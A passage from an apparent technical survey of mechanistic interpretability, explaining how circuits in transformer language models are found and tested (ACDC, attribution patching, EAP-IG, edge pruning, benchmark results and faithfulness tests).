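The next word should be "stone". A model could find this by looking up what follows "river" in the definition, or by counting lines and taking the third argument. The small model seemed to use more than one method. To isolate the lookup method, the researchers added arguments that the docstring skips, like "tower" here, so that counting gives the wrong answer. The model's accuracy dropped from about 75% to 56%, still far above the 17% expected from guessing.

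Three counterfactuals each removed one piece of information. Replacing "stone" in the definition showed that two heads in the last layer copy the answer to the end of the prompt. Replacing the earlier names in the definition showed that heads in layers 1 and 2 (counting from 0) carry information about "river" to the following comma and then to "stone". Replacing the names in the docstring showed that an induction head brings "river" to the last "param", which lets the copying heads find the name that comes after "river".

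One head in layer 1 has two roles in this account. In the definition it passes on information about recent tokens, and at the last "param" it is the induction head. A label that fits a head in one context may therefore be wrong in another, even within a single prompt.

When all but eight heads were patched from counterfactual prompts, the model predicted the right argument 42% of the time. Leaving three more heads unpatched raised this to 58%, slightly above the full model's accuracy. Removing two unhelpful heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%. The eight heads are probably the core of the mechanism, but several others help or hinder it.

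### The same heads in different tasks

If every task had its own circuit, we would learn little about the whole model by finding them one by one. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for components that different circuits share in GPT-2 Medium. They first reproduced the name circuit, then compared it with the circuit for questions about coloured objects. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of the pencil.

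Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78%) were in both the name circuit and the colour circuit. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use the same mover heads to copy the answer. The main difference is that the name circuit uses inhibition heads to steer the movers away from a wrong answer, while the colour circuit steers them towards the right one. The inhibition heads are also active in the colour task, but they spread their effect over all the colours and don't help. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads changed as expected from the name circuit.

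That intervention is better evidence than the overlap, because circuits for unrelated tasks can also overlap heavily. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models and found heavy overlap even between unrelated tasks. Ablating another task's circuit damaged performance almost as much as ablating the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one scoring method and 5.4 with another. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLPs. This criticism applies less directly to the figure from Merullo and colleagues, who counted only heads. They also noted that the name circuit and the greater-than circuit share almost no heads, so a large overlap isn't inevitable.

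*K-MSHC* (2025) found that in a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, the heads used for grammar and arithmetic tasks overlapped by about 20% when weaker heads were included, but very little among the strongest heads.

### The circuits in other models

GPT-2 small is old and small, so it matters whether these findings hold in other models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed the Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, through training on 300 billion tokens. Induction heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens in most of the models, which learned the greater-than task soon after. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, when the models learned the name task or just before. Individual heads later lost their roles to other heads, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. It was also similar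 across model sizes, although larger models had larger circuits.

More recent results are less uniform. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) studied three models that use about a billion parameters per token, selecting heads by their attention patterns and replacing their outputs with averages. On the name task, the most important group was the previous-token heads in Pythia 1B, the S-inhibition heads in OLMo 1B and the name movers in OLMoE. Removing the name movers from Pythia 1B raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. Backup heads could be hiding the name movers' role, since removing them together with the S-inhibition heads made the model prefer the wrong name. There is also reason to be cautious about the numbers, because Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name only 57% of the time, far below the 99.3% originally reported.

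Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, found that ablating one head was enough to ruin performance on the name task in each of three Qwen2.5 models, while in Pythia models it took ablating two to five heads. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, that head is in the first layer, where an ablation may disrupt everything the model does, so this result is weak evidence for a one-head circuit.

Even within one model, a single circuit may not cover the task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote variants of the name task that differed in grammar, in the number of people or in whether the people had names. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested it on related variants. Both circuits worked on the other variant in only 3 of 21 pairs, while only one did in 14 pairs and neither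 did in 4. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compared Pythia's circuits for two templates and found them very similar, though the repeated word "to" in one template may explain the differences.

Some of the complexity seems to come from general language training rather than from the task. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a model with one layer, two heads and no MLPs on a symbolic version of the name task, and it made no mistakes. Roughly, one head adds the vectors for both names and the other adds the right name minus the wrong one, so the wrong name cancels out and twice the right one remains. But the model handled only six names in a fixed format, and its training data included all 60 possible inputs.

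In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) simplified existing models by training them further. After this training, GPT-2 used only 0.22% of its attention connections but predicted text almost as well as before. When it copied a string of letters, far fewer heads accounted for 90% of its behaviour than in the original model, and those heads showed the induction pattern.

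### Why these tasks were easy to patch

All three tasks use fixed templates, so a given position has the same role in every prompt and researchers can average results across prompts. Wang and colleagues computed separate averages for each template, because the same position might hold a verb in one and a noun in another. Success is also easy to score because every answer is a single token, even in greater-than, where many answers are right. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives fixed templates and single-token answers as reasons for choosing the name task.

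The two prompts in each pair also have the same length, but a replacement word can still introduce unwanted differences. In the docstring study, replacing "param" with "arg" gave confusing results because the model treats "param" specially.

To keep the greater-than prompts equal in length, Hanna and colleagues left out years that GPT-2 small treats as single tokens. The model splits 1732 into 17 and 32, but common years such as 1700 are one token. These prompts therefore depend on how the model splits numbers. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that GPT-2 small got 100% of them right and Llama-3-8B got none. Llama-3-8B splits a year into three digits and then one, so its training presumably never included a year that continued after a two-digit token, and it produced whitespace instead.

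## Searching a whole network for a circuit

### The cost of patching everything

Researchers found the circuits for names, years and docstrings through many rounds of patching, choosing by hand what to test next. A program can do most of this work, but the number of runs grows quickly. With k components in the graph and n pairs of inputs, each pair needs two runs to store the clean and counterfactual activations, then one patched run per component, for a total of n(k + 2) forward passes. With 1,000 pairs, testing the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small takes 158,000 passes, and testing its 32,491 edges takes about 32 million.

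Searching larger models or finer graphs takes far more computation. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) consider DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. If each neuron at each position is a node, there are 2.7 billion nodes, and patching them one at a time takes 2.7 billion runs for one pair of prompts.

A circuit is a set of components, so testing them one at a time is not enough. A network with k components has 2^k possible sets, which is too many to try. Researchers instead search greedily, rank components by a quick estimate of their effects, or optimise the whole set at once.

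### ACDC: cutting one edge at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the greedy algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, follows the same order as a manual search:

1. Start with the full graph and sort its nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one by one, from later layers to earlier ones.
3. Cut the edge by giving the receiving node the sender's counterfactual activation. Edges cut earlier stay cut.
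4. Measure how much further this moves the output from the full model's. If the increase is below a threshold τ, make the cut permanent. Otherwise restore the edge.

Write G for the full model, H for the current subgraph, H′ for the same subgraph without the edge, and D for the average KL divergence. ACDC removes the edge if

D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

Suppose τ is 0.01 and the current subgraph has a divergence of 0.200. The search removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence to 0.204, but keeps it if removal would raise the divergence to 0.230. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

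On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. The earlier manual study had found all 68, and they covered all five types of component in that study's circuit. Conmy and colleagues also tried to recover the known circuits for the name and docstring tasks, and two that the tracr compiler had built into small transformers. They varied τ and measured the share of known edges ACDC found and the share of other edges it wrongly included. By this measure, ACDC beat two older pruning methods on the name task, greater-than and one of the compiled programs.

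The results depended heavily on the settings. ACDC did poorly on both compiled programs with counterfactual activations, but recovered them perfectly at any threshold when it replaced activations with zeros. When the metric was the logit difference, it missed the negative name movers, because removing these harmful heads improves the score. With KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds. The published circuits are also an imperfect standard for comparison. The one for the name task has 1,041 edges in this graph, and Conmy and colleagues suspect that the manual circuits include some unnecessary edges and omit some important ones.

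Each of the algorithm's tests measures only the latest increase in divergence, so many small increases can add up. For example, 500 cuts that each add 0.009 would all pass a threshold of 0.01, yet together raise the divergence by 4.5. The order of the tests can also change the result, as it did in one of the experiments. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) replaces the greedy search with an evolutionary one, called PATCHES, for transformers that produce equations.

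ACDC also needs at least one forward pass per edge. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a language model trained on code, and describes ACDC as impractical at that size. Position-aware searches make the graph even larger by giving each token position its own nodes.

### Estimating every patch from one gradient

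Attribution patching avoids the patched runs altogether. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed treating a patch as a small change and estimating its effect from the gradient. Let M be the metric, and treat it as a function of one activation a while everything else stays as it was in the clean run. Noising replaces a with its counterfactual value a′. A first-order Taylor expansion around a gives

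M(a′) ≈ M(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

The estimated effect of the patch is therefore

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

This is the counterfactual activation minus the clean one, multiplied by the gradient (a dot product when the activations are vectors). Two forward passes give a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so the compute per pair doesn't depend on k. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, and patching each of them at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda estimates that attribution patching takes about as much compute as four runs, which is 30,000 times less. For denoising, the researcher takes the gradient in the counterfactual run instead.

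The estimate fails when the metric is far from linear between the clean and counterfactual values. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions. A score a sets the weight on the first position through the sigmoid function, w = 1/(1 + e^−a), and the metric is M = 4w. In the clean run a is 6, so w is 0.998 and M is 3.99. In the counterfactual run a is 0, so w is 0.5 and M is 2. The true effect of the patch is 2 − 3.99 = −1.99.

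The slope of M is 4w(1 − w), which is only 0.0099 at a = 6 because the sigmoid is almost flat there. The estimate is therefore (0 − 6) × 0.0099 = −0.06, about 34 times too small, and a researcher relying on it would discard an important component. For denoising, which starts at a = 0, the slope is 1, so the estimate is 6, three times the true value of 1.99.

On the name task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates matched real patching well for the outputs of heads and most layers, but poorly for the first MLP and for the whole residual stream. One reason for the poor matches is that layer normalisation rescales the residual stream to a fixed size, an operation that is nearly linear for a small change but not when the patch replaces the entire vector. Backup heads also appeared important in the estimates in cases where real patching showed little effect, which was arguably a useful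 error.

### From components to edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges. An edge from component u to component v carries the output of u, written z_u, into the input of v. Its score is

(z_u′ − z_u) · ∇_v M

where ∇_v M is the gradient with respect to the input of v. Edge attribution patching (EAP) ranks all edges by the absolute value of this score and keeps the highest. In a comparison with the known circuits for names, docstrings and greater-than, EAP beat ACDC on two of the three tasks at a small fraction of the cost.

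EAP did so even though its estimates were inaccurate. In the docstring model, which is small enough to patch every edge, they accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects. Syed and colleagues got better results by using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

EAP also can't use KL divergence as the metric. The clean run's divergence from itself is zero, which is the lowest possible value, so the gradient at that point is zero for every edge.

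Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed both this problem and saturation with a method called EAP-IG. The letters IG stand for integrated gradients, an older technique that averages the gradient along a path between two inputs. EAP-IG mixes the token embeddings of the counterfactual input, x′, with those of the clean input, x, in m steps:

score = (z_u′ − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v M(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), summed over k = 1, …, m

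In the sigmoid example, five equal steps from 0 to 6 give an average slope of 0.232 and an estimate of −1.39, which is still too small in magnitude but much closer to −1.99 than −0.06 was. Five steps were also enough in practice, so the method takes about five times as much computation as EAP. A later variant, EAP-GP, follows a curved path to avoid flat regions. According to Seth and colleagues, it takes roughly twice as much computation as EAP-IG.

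Hanna and colleagues compared the faithfulness of circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching of single edges on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG scored about 0.1 higher than EAP on greater-than and at least 0.2 higher on naming the country of a capital city. EAP did worst on subject-verb agreement, where its circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they contained 1,000 edges. Many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges in the circuit, so they received only counterfactual information. At 100 and 200 edges, removing such disconnected components left an empty circuit. The other methods avoided this because they gave a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP.

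Exact patching still did better on the name task, where it passed 0.8 while both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6. EAP-IG improved on EAP mainly in the top 50 or so edges, where its ranking agreed better with exact patching. Its estimates were not consistently more accurate than EAP's. Ranking the top edges correctly may matter more than average accuracy, because most edges rank far too low to be included in the circuit.

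Kramár and colleagues handle saturation differently in AtP\*, a modified version of attribution patching. For the queries and keys of an attention head, AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the computation. In the sigmoid example, the weight changes from 0.998 to 0.5 and the gradient with respect to the weight is 4, so the estimate is exact. Correcting every query and key this way takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

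AtP\* also deals with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 2.0 and an indirect effect of −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total falls to 0.02, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, that effect no longer cancels the direct one.

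Kramár and colleagues rank the components by their estimates, then actually patch them, starting at the top. This catches unimportant components with high estimates, but an important one with a low estimate might never be patched. To limit that risk, they also patch random groups of the remaining components, which puts a statistical bound on how large any missed effect could be.

### When the estimates go wrong

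Work in 2026 has tried to predict the errors of attribution patching as well as reduce them. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, extend the Taylor expansion by one term. With δ = a′ − a,

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the gradient changes. Calculating the whole matrix would take a great deal of computation, but the method only needs its product with δ, which takes one more backward pass. The size of the second term divided by the size of the first is called a reliability score, although a high value means the estimate is unreliable.

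In the sigmoid example, the second term is −0.18, three times the original estimate of −0.06. A term this large is a clear warning that the original estimate is unreliable, but adding it only improves the estimate to −0.24, because the curve changes too much between 6 and 0. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one gives −1.95.

They tested the correction on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, they measured the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. These are some of the results:

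| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The one-step correction greatly increased the error on the name task in Pythia-410M, because the patches were too large for a second-order expansion. On factual recall, the five-step correction removed about a fifth of the error in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and less than a tenth in the other three models.

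Such errors can affect a circuit. For example, a head in GPT-2 small that detects duplicate names has the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th, and its reliability score of 1.32 had marked the original estimate as suspect. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 on this score caught 89% of the seriously wrong estimates, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were seriously wrong.

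Zhang and Wang also looked for the source of the error. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the neuron's own curvature left errors of over 750%, which was worse than no correction. They conclude that local repairs such as the one in AtP\* are incomplete. The argument is plausible, but they did not include AtP\* in their comparison, and its repair covers attention weights rather than neurons.

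Another option is to learn the errors from examples. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) patches a few components exactly, then uses the errors in their estimates to correct the estimates for other components or other prompts. It includes the compute used for the exact patches when judging whether the correction is worthwhile. The paper cautions that accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit, since a circuit test changes many components at once.

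### Learning a mask

Mask learning optimises the whole circuit together. In Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues give every edge a number z between 0 and 1. The input to component i is then a mixture of clean and counterfactual contributions from the earlier components j:

input to i = Σ [z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · y_j′]

Here y_j is the output of component j in the current run and y_j′ is its output on the counterfactual input. The value of z is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the mask by gradient descent, so that the output stays close to the full model's while most values of z move towards 0. The edges with z above a threshold, such as 0.5, then form the circuit.

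Because of this mixing, each component receives its own version of the residual stream, so the program must store every earlier output separately, which takes much more memory. When only edges had masks, the search also tended to get stuck with too many edges. Bhaskar and colleagues solved this second problem by adding a mask for each node, which can remove all of that node's outgoing edges together.

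When the name task used 30 templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit in GPT-2 small that was as faithful as the next-best method's but had 2.65 times fewer edges. On a single template, the older methods were competitive except when the circuits were very small. Edge Pruning also recovered both compiled tracr programs perfectly.

The largest test searched CodeLlama-13B for circuits that evaluate Boolean expressions. One circuit came from prompts with instructions and another from prompts with worked examples. Each had about 1,500 edges, less than 0.04% of the model's total, and matched the full model's performance. The larger circuit contained 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, and each worked well on the other's prompts. This suggests that the model evaluates the expressions in much the same way with both kinds of prompt.

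### What each kind of search misses

None of the three approaches recovers the full mechanism when edges are redundant in the OR sense, meaning that a component needs only one of two edges, A and B. If ACDC tests A first, removing it has no effect, so ACDC cuts it. B is then essential and stays. Testing B first would have left A instead. A ranking based on noising gives both edges a score of zero, so the resulting circuit may contain neither. A learned mask is optimized over both edges together, but training favors using few edges, so there is no benefit to keeping the second. ACDC and the mask each keep one edge, so their circuits still work.

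The approaches differ more when many edges each make a small contribution. ACDC may cut them all, because each removal has little effect on its own. A ranking scores each edge as if the rest of the network were intact, but the researcher then removes most of it. Mask learning handles this case best, because it measures the combined loss during training. However, its result depends on the optimiser's settings and on having enough examples to avoid fitting quirks of the data. The replacement values matter for every method. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that changing them may change the circuit that a search returns for the same model and task.

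### The benchmark and the shared task

Studies of these methods used different tasks and metrics, so Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) to compare the methods on the same ones. Its circuit track pairs every input with a fixed counterfactual and covers four tasks: names, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

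The benchmark plots faithfulness, f, against the fraction of edges in the circuit, k, and takes two areas from the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and rewards methods that find helpful components. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1:

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

A perfect CMD is 0. Random circuits score about 0.7, because they recover almost nothing until they contain more than half of the edges. Very small circuits have little influence on CMD, so a method whose circuits failed completely with fewer than 1% of the edges and worked perfectly with more would still score about 0.01.

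The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a public competition, used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight circuit-finding methods from three teams. One team's hybrid method averaged the scores of EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and an Edge Pruning mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, then selected from the remaining edges by integer programming. The third scored complete paths from input to output instead of single edges.

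The first column of the table shows how well each method separates the edges of a known circuit from the rest, in a small transformer trained to contain that circuit (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The other columns give CMD scores, where lower is better.

| Method | Known circuit | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Harder science, Llama-3.1 |
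|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | – |
| Shared task: hybrid | – | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | 0.04 | – |
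| Shared task: stable edges | – | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | – |
| Shared task: paths | – | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 | – | – |

Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG with blended inputs first on average across both measures. The gradient methods often did far better than exact patching, which they are supposed to approximate. This may be because exact patching was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, or because it still scores edges one at a time. Integrated gradients didn't always help, and plain EAP did best on the harder science questions.

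The shared task brought only small gains in CMD over the best existing methods, partly because many scores were already close to 0. The gains in CPR were clearer. On names in GPT-2 small, the hybrid scored 2.43, against 2.30 for exact patching and 1.85 for EAP-IG. As with faithfulness, circuits can score above 1 by leaving out harmful components. The combined methods covered only three pairs of model and task. The method that selected stable edges did well almost everywhere, but it did worse than plain EAP on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, scoring 0.45 against 0.09. Arad and colleagues consider combining methods promising, which seems reasonable, but the results don't show that it works for larger models.

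### Ranking components without counterfactuals

Every method in the table except random selection was run with counterfactual inputs, and writing good ones takes work. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) proposes a spectral method that ranks components using only paraphrases of the original prompts. For each of 100 examples, it computes the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights, rather than its activations, and averages it over five paraphrases. It then applies singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in which a set of vectors varies, to the gradients of each layer's heads and MLP separately. A component scores highly if the gradients in its group point in consistent directions and the component accounts for a large share of the main directions.

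On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method ranked heads about as well as EAP and EAP-IG, and sometimes better. The researchers tested the rankings by replacing the activations of the highest-ranked heads with counterfactual ones and measuring how quickly performance fell. On the name task, the method's top ten heads all belonged to the 26-head circuit from 2022, as did EAP-IG's.

The method also picked out nine components, mostly heads in the first three layers, that helped with all 12 tasks. Patching between two similar prompts could easily miss such components. But the spectral method ranks only whole heads and MLP matrices, so it doesn't show how they connect. Zhang and colleagues still needed counterfactual inputs to check the ranking. For structured tasks, paraphrases may be harder to find than counterfactuals. Changing one number in a sum is easy, but there are few other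 ways to write the same sum without changing its tokens or their positions.

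## Testing whether a discovered circuit is right

Researchers usually judge a discovered circuit by its faithfulness. But this score is an average over one set of prompts, with one kind of ablation, and a different circuit might score just as well. For the name task, Wang and colleagues built a simpler baseline circuit whose logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, at least as close as that of their 26-head circuit. Faithfulness alone therefore gave them no reason to prefer the more detailed circuit.

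### How the score moves with the ablation

To measure faithfulness, researchers must choose how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths, what values to replace them with, and at which token positions. They can remove information from a clean run or restore it to a counterfactual one, either in the circuit or in everything outside it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compares seven well-known studies and finds that no two made the same choices.

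The paper then retests the name circuit. In the original study, Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads at specific positions by replacing their outputs with averages, and the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. Ablating edges instead of heads gave substantially higher scores. Using counterfactual activations instead of averages lowered the scores, as did ablating every position. The published hypothesis specifies edges at particular positions, so a test that ablates edges at specific positions is arguably the fairest. The median score on that test was well over 100%.

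The score even depends on whether you average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. In a made-up example, the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit a much higher score. The middle half of their single-prompt scores spans up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

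Some of this variation reflects real differences in what the circuit has to do. Zero ablation destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include whatever supplies it. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports which ablation was used.

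### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual requirements for a circuit into statistical tests. They ran these tests on the circuits for names, greater-than and docstrings, an induction circuit from a small transformer, and two programs compiled into transformers with tracr.

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model prompt by prompt. If they are equally good, each should get the higher score about half the time. The independence test ablates the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are still statistically related to the full model's. The minimality test removes one edge from the circuit and measures how much the circuit's output changes. It compares this change with the effect of removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit,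 which is assumed to do nothing useful.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled program: reverse a list | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled program: proportion of x's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These tests are strict. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does worse than the model, but not by how much, so a circuit that scored 0.01 lower on every prompt would fail. The minimality test removes edges one at a time, so an edge with a backup can look unnecessary. Passing the equivalence or independence test only means that the data didn't reveal a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

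Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests that compare each circuit with 100 random ones. The name and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This is strong evidence that they are not arbitrary subgraphs, since the name circuit has only about 3% of the edges. But the researchers could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and a fifth of the name circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

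The damage from ablating a circuit is a poor measure of the circuit's quality. With counterfactual activations, ablating only the name circuit or the greater-than circuit changed performance more than ablating the whole model. This did not happen with zero ablation, so mixing activations from two inputs probably caused it.

### Ordinary inputs on which a circuit fails

Averages can hide prompts on which the circuit and the model give completely different answers. To find such prompts, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 counterfactual inputs for each of the name, greater-than and docstring tasks. They measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's for all one million pairs per task.

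On the name task, the average divergence was 5.15 and the highest was 14.64. The worst case was a sentence about Tiffany and Sean that ended "Sean gave a basketball to". GPT-2 small strongly favoured "Tiffany", while the circuit's top answer was "them". Six of the ten worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit respond to romantic objects. The ten cases alone only weakly support this, because four use the same sentence about a kiss and another four involve a basketball.

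This was a harsher test than the original, because the two sentences in a pair could differ in place and object as well as in names. When the researchers restored the original pairing, the average divergence fell to 0.59, so most of it had come from the choice of counterfactuals. But the circuit still failed badly on some sentences, and its worst divergence was 15 standard deviations above the average. In such cases it gave a high probability to the repeated name or a name from the counterfactual sentence. The greater-than circuit did much better, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases under the harsher pairing.

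A circuit can also succeed where its explanation predicts failure. According to the published account, the name circuit identifies the wrong name by its repetition, so it should do poorly when both names appear twice. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested GPT-2 small on 200 such prompts. The full model preferred the right name about 89% of the time, and the circuit alone did so almost every time. The selected heads can therefore do the task, but they must use some cue besides repetition.

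### Different circuits for the same task

More than one circuit may pass every test. For example, a network could compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, as "x or y, but not both" or as "x without y, or y without x". If the network contained units for both versions, a researcher could find two circuits that make no errors but have different explanations.

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in small networks of MLP layers trained on Boolean functions. As Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise the study, the networks were small enough to list every valid explanation. The researchers tried finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and also proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. With the first strategy, several circuits reproduced a network without error, and a single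 circuit could have several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms could match the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

In June 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues reported a similar problem in the Pythia language models. The task was to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, so the correct next word was the target. The counterfactual replaced the repeated words with other random ones. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a control condition that mixed all four. They ran ACDC 75 times, using three fresh datasets for each combination of five models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) and five conditions.

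All the circuits beat 100 random ones of the same size. In the four larger models, each circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less. Nearly all of them would count as good circuits by the usual standards, yet they had quite different edges. The table gives the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either.

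| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

Circuits from the same band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands, so someone who ran the search once per band might conclude that the model has a special mechanism for rare words. The transfer test checks this by starting with the core, the edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions, and adding the edges that it selected in only one. If those extra edges do something special for rare words, they should improve accuracy on rare words much more than on common ones. Transfer efficiency is the average improvement on the other conditions divided by the improvement on the edges' own condition. In Pythia-1.4B,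 the extra edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 point.

The extra edges therefore help with copying in general. They also look like artifacts of the search, since only about 1% appeared in all three runs for their condition. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered almost all of the full circuit's accuracy.

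In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored 72% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Their second task, subject-verb agreement, supports that explanation. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger on this task, and the difference reversed in four of the five models, while transfer efficiency was still 94% to 99%.

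### Keeping components or keeping edges

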